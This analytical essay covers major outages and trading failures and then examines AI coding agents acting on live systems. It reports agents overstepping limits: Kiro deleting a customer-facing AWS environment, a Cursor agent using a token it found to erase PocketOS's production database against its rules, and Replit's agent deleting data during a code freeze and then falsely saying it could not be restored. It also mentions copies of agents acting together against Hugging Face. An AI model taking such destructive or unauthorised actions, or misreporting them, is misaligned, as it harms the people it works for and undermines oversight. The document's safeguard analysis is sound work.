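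Most of the harm was delay. Windows Central reports that Microsoft lost no email and eventually delivered every message. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) relays a different reading of the final report, that some messages never reached their recipients. Both could be roughly true, since a bounced message returns to its sender rather than being lost. Either way, people could resend their messages, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair millions of machines by hand.

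The outage comes close to the lower level of a super blunder. It affected health care, courts, police and business in many countries within hours, and it probably cost billions. But it lasted only one day, and most of the affected services kept running, though they were slower and more awkward.

Microsoft said within days that the cause was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista reports that the company ruled out any use of AI tools. Outsiders can't check this, and Microsoft has a reason to deny that AI tools were involved, because it sells AI coding tools. But its explanation is detailed and makes sense without AI, and nobody has produced evidence against it. The failure did affect AI assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic, which use Microsoft 365 to read their customers' email and calendars. Many of those requests failed.

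### The router in Arkansas

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, radar and radio connections at American air traffic control centres became unstable. *Why were thousands of US flights grounded?* (Patnaha, 2026) reports that the FAA noticed the problem at 3:36 pm Eastern time and at 3:54 ordered all departures to stop. It lifted the order at about 8:15. This was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

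The trouble spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which control high-altitude traffic between airports. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, cites the agency's figure of roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. The server in Google's example could handle 10,000 requests a second. Although a web server and a router do different jobs, the contrast suggests that the old equipment had little spare capacity. In its early findings, the FAA traced the flood to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network became stable when L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked traffic from both sites.

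Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress the most complete explanation on 1 December, based on a preliminary analysis. As FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports, an L3Harris technician first tried to install a new router at El Dorado on 21 October and gave up. He returned on 13 November and struggled again. He didn't know that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He eventually forced the installation through, and the router flooded the rest of the network with messages over a backup copper line.

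The companies describe the cause differently. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new router, says the device worked as the installer had configured it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, an analysis by Cisco, whose older routers received the flood, found that L3Harris had switched on a broadcasting feature in routers at the edge of the network, when such routers belong at its centre.

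All of them have an interest in the answer, including the FAA, which pays L3Harris about $950 million a year and is supposed to supervise its work. Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, because two routers can work together when engineers set them up correctly and still fail when one has the wrong settings and a bad line. It is still unclear why the Amarillo site also sent too much traffic, and why a flood from so few places could reach centres across the country.

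In networking, "flooding" usually means that each router passes a message to all its neighbours, which pass it on in turn. If every router had three new neighbours, one message would become three, then nine, then 27. This spreads urgent news, such as a broken line, effectively, but it spreads useless messages just as effectively. The public accounts are too brief to show whether the messages multiplied exactly this way.

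By then, L3Harris had installed 400 of the new routers, of which 69 were operating, and it planned to convert more than 3,600. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that 68 routers of the same model had been working. As with Microsoft's July fix, those successes were weak evidence of reliability, since most of the routers had presumably not encountered a faulty fibre line. The rollout was less than two per cent complete when a new router helped to stop departures nationwide. Even if a staged rollout limits how many machines have a new fault, the effects of one faulty machine can still spread widely.

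### Hours to find the source, minutes to stop the planes

The flood stopped and the network recovered once L3Harris blocked the two sites, so most of the four hours went on finding them. Hindustan Times reports that an FAA employee helped pinpoint El Dorado hours after the trouble began, and that Cisco, in its analysis, blamed L3Harris's slow detection for prolonging the disruption. In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor caused a similar failure that disrupted hundreds of flights, and an alarm meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers did not work. Better monitoring could have greatly shortened the 2026 ground stop, but a faster alert would hardly have helped Microsoft.

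The FAA's overload depended on a continuing flood from outside the failed equipment, so cutting off the source ended it. By contrast, sending the Teams traffic back to the other gateway at the height of Microsoft's outage would not have revived the servers that had already stopped, because that overload sustained itself.

Estimates of the number of cancelled flights vary widely. The FAA counted about 12,462 on the day, and Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* attributes 9,082 of these to major airlines. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* also gives a count of 9,132 from the flight tracker FlightAware. Reuters had reported just over 6,600, probably because it counted earlier, while airlines were still cancelling flights. The FAA warned that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation, so its total is an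 upper limit on the number the ground stop caused. The Associated Press reported that the disruption could have affected more than 1.5 million travellers.

Nobody died, even though about 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA ordered the ground stop. Controllers landed them using the radar and radio channels that worked throughout. The FAA stopped departures 18 minutes after noticing the instability, before anyone understood the cause. The ground stop acted as a manual circuit breaker. It caused much of the economic damage but prevented something worse.

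Air traffic control can keep aircraft safely on the ground until engineers find the fault, but hospitals and power grids can't pause their work.

Rumours about AI followed this outage, as they did the NSA and bank outages of the same week. The FAA had recently begun introducing SMART, an AI-enhanced tool. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection on the day of the outage, according to Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026) in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*. The denial was self-interested, but later findings support it, since every account traces the failure to the network's routers.

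### When automatic systems get in each other's way

Automatic systems can also start an outage by conflicting with each other, as they did at Amazon Web Services on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to Amazon's public summary, the outage began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find DynamoDB through an entry in the internet's address directory. Amazon runs several copies of the program that updates this entry so that updates continue if one copy fails, but having several copies also made a conflict possible. One copy fell behind while a second installed a newer list of addresses and began deleting old lists. The slow copy then replaced the new list with its outdated one, and the second copy deleted that list because it was old, which left the entry with no addresses. Each copy had followed its instructions, but the program couldn't repair the entry,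 so engineers restored it by hand after more than two and a half hours. By then the system that starts new virtual servers had too much overdue work to catch up, and full recovery took until the next afternoon.

The software that manages staged rollouts can also have a latent defect. In 2020 Microsoft prepared an update for Azure AD, the service that signs users in to its other products. The update should have gone through five groups over several days, starting with one that contained no customer data. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes Microsoft's finding that a defect in the release system sent it to all five at once. Microsoft tried to reverse the update within minutes, but the same defect had corrupted the records that the automatic rollback needed, so engineers had to reverse it manually. Because one defect disabled both the staged rollout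 and the automatic rollback, this was a common-cause failure like the one on Flight 855.

After the 2026 outage, Microsoft planned to change how it redistributes traffic and how Teams traffic responds to trouble, and to make its failure zones smaller. These changes are meant to limit the spread of a fault, so they should help even if the next defect doesn't involve locks. They also mean that some users will sometimes lose service while servers elsewhere sit idle.

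An AI agent running such a gateway would move traffic, take servers out for maintenance and restart them. On 12 November, the maintenance and the Teams move were both within Microsoft's normal limits, so a safeguard that checked an agent's actions one at a time would probably have approved both. A limit on the total load the gateway could accept would have been more useful, whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent ordered the move.

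## Losses faster than people could react: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

US regulators have investigated two market failures in which trading programs acted far faster than the people in charge of them could react. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, a software error at the stockbroker Knight Capital cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The programs followed short, fixed rules, and few people would call them AI today.

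### A sale paced by volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5–6 per cent within minutes, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. This is a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The first of two severe shortages of buyers came in the E-Mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

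MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives the regulators' account of the crash. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Many buyers had already left because of worries about Greek debt. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

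The company gave the job to a program that sold at a pace of 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that also factored in price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

Pacing sales by volume usually makes sense, because heavy trading tends to mean plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. Once they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, they began to sell, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program counted these resales as volume and sold faster.

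A simple formula, adapted from *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013), describes the feedback:

sales next minute = 0.09 × (ordinary volume + k × sales this minute)

Here k is the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells. Suppose ordinary volume is 10,000 contracts a minute. If k is zero, the program sells 900 a minute. If k is 5, its sales climb and level off at about 1,640 a minute, and if k is 10, they level off at 9,000. If k is above about 11, sales grow without limit. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how the same 9 per cent rule can lead to steady or runaway selling, depending on what other people's programs do.

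### Five seconds without trading

By 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy E-Minis were below 1 per cent of their morning level, and the price had dropped 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, told the SEC that the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in the last half-second or so. The final 6 points took five thousandths of a second and came from a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

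Only about 1,100 contracts changed hands in that half-second, far fewer than the high-frequency traders had just traded among themselves. These trades moved the price so much because hardly any buyers were left.

At that point an automatic circuit breaker at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased and buyers returned. The price steadied when trading resumed and, according to CME Group, then rose by more than 40 points. Five seconds is too short for people to investigate, but long enough for programs to send new offers. We can't be sure from one recovery that the pause caused it, because prices that had fallen so far below their usual value might have risen again anyway.

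The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were recovering rapidly. Its selling evidently did much less harm once buyers had returned.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move, so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. Each firm had good reason to do this, but so many stopped at the same time that some shares had almost no buyers. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

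The exchanges stayed open throughout, so orders to trade at any price went through. Some were filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder quotes that trading firms posted far from the market price because exchange rules required them to post a price. Shares in some companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. But more than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their earlier price. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 level.

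The exchange's pause helped because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas when firms paused one by one, buyers left while sellers kept selling.

### Did the large sale start it?

Economists still disagree about the cause. In the regulators' account, the fall spread from E-Minis to ordinary shares through arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue instead that the crash began when arbitrage broke down. Arbitrage connects a seller in one market with buyers in all the others, so they think its failure left the fund with only the buyers in its own market.

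Their main evidence is timing. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same share drifted apart on different exchanges seconds before the plunge, citing the manufacturer 3M as an example. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen says the shares where these gaps appeared first were also the first to crash. He says the fund did most of its selling after arbitrage broke down, and calls it a victim. At the worst moment, E-Minis sold for over 1 per cent less than SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. He estimates this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

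The timing doesn't rule out the fund's sale as a cause, though. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more E-Minis than they bought, and the fund's 35,000 sales more than account for the difference. Arbitrage might also have failed because the sale had used up the arbitrageurs' capacity to trade. Both explanations could be partly right, and Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in the abstract of their paper, *The Flash Crash*. US authorities later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he never meant to fill, but how much those orders mattered is also disputed.

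In *The flash crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-Mini trade on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. On LSE's business blog, they explain that these firms took on little risk compared with the amount on sale and tended to sell just before prices dropped. If so, the market could have crashed without any program malfunctioning.

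Researchers disagree about whether there was early warning of the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, say that a measure they developed showed trading becoming more dangerous for the firms that normally stand ready to buy, in the hours and days beforehand. Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, calculated that the measure reached its record level only after the crash and was a poor predictor of short-term price swings. People could have used a warning hours ahead, but the price gaps that Menkveld describes came only seconds ahead, which is enough time for an automatic halt but not for people to discuss what to do.

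### Old code on the eighth server

No automatic halt stopped Knight Capital's error in 2012. Knight, which was involved in about a tenth of all US share trading, used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC describes what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

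SMARS still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if switched on, but it stayed off for seven years.

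In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had started it, a yes-or-no marker on each order. When the flag was set to "yes", servers with the new code sent the order to the new programme, but servers with the old code still started Power Peg. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The staged rollout could not expose the mistake because the new programme didn't start until 1 August.

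On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started running the old Power Peg code. Over about 45 minutes, that code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second.

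Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, and orders with the flag kept arriving, so all seven began making the same error as the eighth.

Going back to an earlier version is usually a safe response to a bad release, and it eventually ended Microsoft's email outage. It failed at Knight because the engineers restored the old program without changing the incoming orders, and the flag in those orders meant something different in the old program.

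### What a faster stop would have saved

Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute on average. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved roughly $409 million. The saving would probably have been larger, because the error affected only one server until the engineers spread it to the other seven.

The calculation is also approximate because Knight did not lose a fixed amount on each trade. It ended the morning holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not have, and its loss depended on the prices at which it could undo those positions.

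Knight's senior staff noticed the trouble almost immediately, when they saw large positions building up as the market opened, but they lost time deciding what to do. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not show the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedures for when to disconnect a faulty system. It stayed connected to the market while it looked for the cause, whereas the FAA halted departures in 2026 before it understood its network failure.

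An automatic limit could have stopped the trading in far less than five minutes. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, to a total of $6.65 billion. A working limit would have tripped in under a second at that rate, or in about seven seconds at an eighth of it. Knight's final loss was about 7 per cent of its positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000. The account also held positions from other sources, so the limit would sometimes have stopped legitimate trading.

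### Price bands and pre-trade checks

Regulators had already required such a limit. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted its market access rule, which took effect in stages during 2011. The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and block any that look mistaken or duplicated, or that would take the firm past a preset financial limit.

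Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, about as much as the firm had lost every 70 seconds during the malfunction, in its first case under the rule.

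The SEC's first step was to pause trading for five minutes in any major stock whose price had moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Such a pause starts only after somebody has traded at a bad price. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing it with price bands, known as limit up/limit down, which block trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either way for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

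Price bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010, but they are a weaker defence against an error like Knight's. The SEC found that only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent with Knight doing most of the trading. Bands also move with recent prices, so a steady drift can stay inside them. Pre-trade limits work better against such an error because they apply to a single firm's orders, whatever happens to prices.

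Bands can also disrupt trading. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes them led to trading halts in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth over $600,000 each, briefly traded at about $185, and the exchange later cancelled those trades.

A broader circuit breaker stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day. Regulators lowered the threshold to that level after the flash crash, which had not triggered the old one. The breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. A halt gives buyers who have withdrawn time to return, but prices can still fall afterwards if the news is bad. On 16 March the index closed 12 per cent down despite the halt.

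In April 2025, when new American tariffs caused heavy selling, the S&P 500 fell about 6 per cent on the worst day. The fall was too small to trigger the trading halt. Markets absorbed the selling without it, so the episode provides little evidence of how well the halt works.

The flash crash also showed that linked markets can move in opposite directions, since E-Minis were recovering while many shares were still falling. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require the same price limits for shares and the futures based on them. It had a commercial interest in tighter rules for other exchanges, but the events of that afternoon support its recommendation.

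The exchanges' own computers can also fail. In August 2013, connection problems with another exchange overloaded a data system and stopped trading in Nasdaq shares for more than three hours. The following year the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other central market systems to test their technology, keep backups and report serious failures. It doesn't cover ordinary brokers, so it wouldn't have applied to Knight.

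### Why the market survived, and why other services can't simply stop

The $460 million loss was a disaster for Knight, but much of the money went to the traders on the other side, who had bought from Knight too cheaply or sold to it at too high a price. Customers could send their orders to other brokers, and the exchanges kept working. Investors put $400 million into Knight within days, and in July 2013 it merged with GETCO, another trading firm. A rescue like this depends on other firms being healthy, and they might not be if many of them traded using the same faulty AI model.

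Stopping a market for a few hours does little harm. When trading in Nasdaq shares stopped in 2013, the main Nasdaq index closed that day only 0.2 per cent above where it had frozen. Investors who needed money that afternoon had to wait, but they still owned their shares.

Exchanges can also cancel recent trades. In 2010, buyers and sellers of US shares had three working days to hand over the money and the shares, so an exchange could cancel a trade before that happened. But cancelling a trade hurts people who have acted on it. If an arbitrageur buys in one market and sells in another, and an exchange cancels one of those trades, the arbitrageur is still bound by the other. Fear of this was one reason firms stopped buying during the flash crash. Exchanges therefore cancel only trades at extreme prices. They cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to bear the rest of its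 losses.

A hospital can't make up for three hours without a working ventilator by running it for longer the next day. Power grids have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so switching off the whole grid to stop an error would cause the blackout engineers were trying to prevent. Automatic safeguards in such systems have to disconnect the faulty part and keep the rest running, which is much harder than closing a market.

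## AI agents with access to live systems: the AWS outage of December 2025

Amazon and the Financial Times agree that an AI agent was involved in an AWS outage in December 2025 but disagree about whether it caused the outage. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon launched that July and also sells to customers. The outage was small, but it is the clearest reported case of an AI agent disrupting a cloud service.

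### What the two sides say

The Financial Times reported on the outage in February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, these sources said that AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use in mid-December. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

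An environment is the collection of servers, databases and settings that a service runs on. Engineers often describe one in a file, and a program builds it from that description. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, says Kiro used CloudFormation, Amazon's program for doing this. Deleting a faulty environment and building a new one is a sensible repair on a test system because it clears out whatever went wrong, but on a live system customers lose the service until the new environment is built.

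Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only the cost-tracking tool, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted, so the 13-hour figure depends on the newspaper's sources.

The affected region was one of two in mainland China, according to a statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. AWS runs its Chinese regions separately from the rest of its cloud, and Quinn says Cost Explorer failed across all of them. These accounts could both be true if one region supplied Cost Explorer to both regions. Either way, few people outside China would have noticed the outage.

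The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*, a spokesperson said the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing where it happened.

### What each side means by "cause"

The newspaper's sources attributed the outage to Kiro's deletion of the environment, while Amazon pointed to the permissions that made the deletion possible. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Both explanations can be true. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, but the engineer, with the same permissions and no agent, might well have chosen a less drastic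 repair. We can't tell, because neither side has described the original problem.

Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. This is true, but the risk depends on how often such mistakes happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers with excessive permissions make a destructive mistake in one of every 100,000 changes, and agents in one of every 10,000. Amazon's argument would still be correct, but replacing engineers with agents would cause ten times as many outages. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates. Even if the rates were equal, agents that made ten times as many changes would make ten times as many mistakes.

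According to The Decoder, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. Engineers usually have more access than any one task needs because their employer trusts them not to misuse it, but an agent that inherits this access hasn't been shown to be as trustworthy.

AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but this engineer did not need that approval. Amazon says Kiro asks its user for permission by default. In its statements, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro asked before this deletion, so either one person approved it or nobody did. A second reviewer might have stopped it.

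AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it no longer considered one engineer's judgement a sufficient check. The Decoder thinks the new rule fits badly with blaming the user. However, the rule doesn't show that Kiro was at fault, because companies also add checks after purely human mistakes.

Amazon has a clear interest in protecting Kiro's reputation, since it sells the tool and, as Engadget reports, set a goal for 80 per cent of its developers to use it every week. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge their motives. The OECD's monitor classes the outage as an AI incident because Kiro malfunctioned. Amazon would reject that description, but the OECD's definition also covers harm from the use of an AI system, so the outage could qualify even if Kiro didn't malfunction.

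### Deleted databases

Better evidence about how agents cause damage comes from smaller companies, because the people involved published more detail. In April 2026 an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* gives the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its login details didn't work. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

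According to Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was able to do this because it found a token on the user's computer, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, but this one covered everything in the customer's account. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used an older interface meant for programs, which deleted the volume immediately.

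Crane at first believed that the newest usable backup was three months old and that his customers had lost every booking made since. He said PocketOS's backups were in the same volume as the database. Railway says it also keeps disaster backups at another site, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable. This was a common-cause failure, because one command removed both the database and its backups from the customer's view. Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

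When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Language models can write a plausible explanation of an action whether or not it describes what led to it, so this list is weaker evidence than the many people who read it as a confession assumed. The deletion itself shows that the explicit safety rules PocketOS had put in the agent's instructions were not enough to prevent it. Such instructions make a deletion less likely, but an agent cannot delete anything using a token that lacks permission to delete.

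Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion. The agent took only nine seconds, so no alarm would have allowed Crane to step in, but somebody would probably notice a missing database within two days. The delay doesn't keep the service running in the meantime, but it makes recovery much easier.

Two months earlier, an engineer named Alexey Grigorev had a similar accident while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to mistake real systems for duplicates it could safely delete, and it deleted them. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, says he lost two and a half years of students' work from his course platform and all the automatic backups. AWS support helped him restore the database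 in about 24 hours.

Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes. Claude Code can ask before it acts, but some programmers turn off many of these requests to save time. An engineer who gets 200 requests a day and takes ten seconds to read each one spends more than half an hour a day on them, though nearly all are for harmless actions. After a few weeks the engineer may approve them without reading. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo would make more sense, but the agent or its software would have to recognise those actions.

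The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025 at Replit, whose software lets people build applications by describing them. Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software founder, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. It could do this because it worked on the live database instead of a separate copy. The deletion affected records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's ordinary tool for returning to an earlier version. *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, by the developer danilchenko, counts four such deletions in ten months, including those at Replit and PocketOS. The count covers only cases people made public, so it is weak evidence of how common such deletions are.

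In each of the three cases, one customer lost one system and eventually got the data back. Two of the customers needed help from the hosting company's staff, who could give it because few others needed the same help then.

### Bad advice at Amazon's shop

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four severe failures in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one lasted six hours and kept shoppers from paying, seeing prices or reaching their accounts. An early draft of an internal document for a meeting about the failures listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

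Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that the engineer's mistake had a wider effect than its systems should have allowed. Amazon has not said whether this incident was the six-hour failure.

The deleted line doesn't prove that AI caused the other failures, since the people who removed it may have been correcting an error. But Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shop's technology, also wrote that good practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. The safest reading is that AI contributed to one failure and that its role in the others is unproven.

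If Amazon's version is correct, restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented the outage, because the agent only gave advice and a person with legitimate access carried it out. A human in the loop protects a system only if that person can tell when the advice is wrong. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some colleagues had become so reliant on AI that they no longer reviewed code at all. That is one person's impression, but it describes how a check can disappear while the official procedure stays the same.

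### How well agents repair systems

AI agents and models did poorly in early tests of whether they could find and fix faults in computing systems. *OpenRCA* (2025) gave language models the records of 335 failures in three companies' systems, including logs and performance measurements, and asked them to identify the cause of each. The best model, Claude 3.5 working as an agent, solved about 11 per cent. *ITBench* (2025) put agents in a running system with deliberately introduced faults and asked them to repair it. They resolved fewer than one in seven of the outages.

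Those tests used models from 2024. Newer models are much better at computing tasks in general, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agent can do in late 2026. They are also the wrong measure of outage risk. Two agents could each fix 90 faults out of 100, but the first might ask for help with the other ten while the second deletes a live database in one of them. Their success rates would be the same, but only the first would be safe to leave in charge. A useful test would also count how often a failed repair made things worse.

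Evidence on AI-written code is more recent, though it concerns a different task. Nolan cites a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. She also cites an analysis of 470 proposed changes to public software projects, in which AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many problems as human-written code. The analysis came from CodeRabbit, which sells code reviews and benefits from such findings. One of its executives described AI-written code that looked valid but would have crashed the company's own database if somebody had not caught it before release.

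### How local errors could become large

None of these errors came close to a super blunder. Analysts at Forrester, a research firm, blamed the outages of November 2026 on ordinary failures in very complex systems and dismissed speculation that rogue agents had caused them, according to ITPro's *Analysts dispel 'conspiracy theories' surrounding recent tech outages*. An agent's mistake could become large only if it reached a system that many others depend on, or if many agents made it at about the same time.

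Wider permissions make the first of these more likely, and companies have good reasons to grant them. The software engineer Boris Tane argues that agents should be the first to respond when a system fails, and should call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Microsoft's engineers took eight hours to identify the cause of their email outage, and an agent that found it in one hour would have shortened the disruption. An agent can find a cause with permission only to read logs, but Tane also wants agents to fix what they can, which requires permission to change the system.

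Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares putting an AI agent on call to automating a control system, because the agent takes actions to keep a system healthy. He considers AI agents the most complex software ever built. Engineers would therefore rely on software they understand poorly to control software they understand better. The cases so far only partly support the prediction in his title, but simpler automatic systems already interfere with each other, as the AWS outage of October 2025 showed.

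The October outage also shows why shared control systems matter. It lasted 15 hours, according to Engadget, only slightly longer than the Kiro outage reportedly did, yet it disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services. The database that failed in October supported much of AWS, whereas hardly anything depends on Cost Explorer. If an agent had deleted and rebuilt a system like that database, its mistake could have reached the lower level of a super blunder without involving any other agent. Operators can prevent this by keeping agents away from such systems, or by letting them change only one region at a time.

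If many copies of an agent made mistakes independently, the damage would be expensive but manageable. Suppose 10,000 companies each give agents 100 repair tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 ends with a deleted database. That makes ten deletions a day across unrelated companies. Now suppose a cloud provider changes an error message, and agents running the same model wrongly treat it as a reason to delete and rebuild. If this happens in one task out of 100, the agents will delete more than 400 databases in an hour. The support staff who restored Grigorev's database in a day would then have hundreds of customers waiting.

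Copies can also influence each other directly. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents acted together against Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This is evidence that a course of action can spread among copies.

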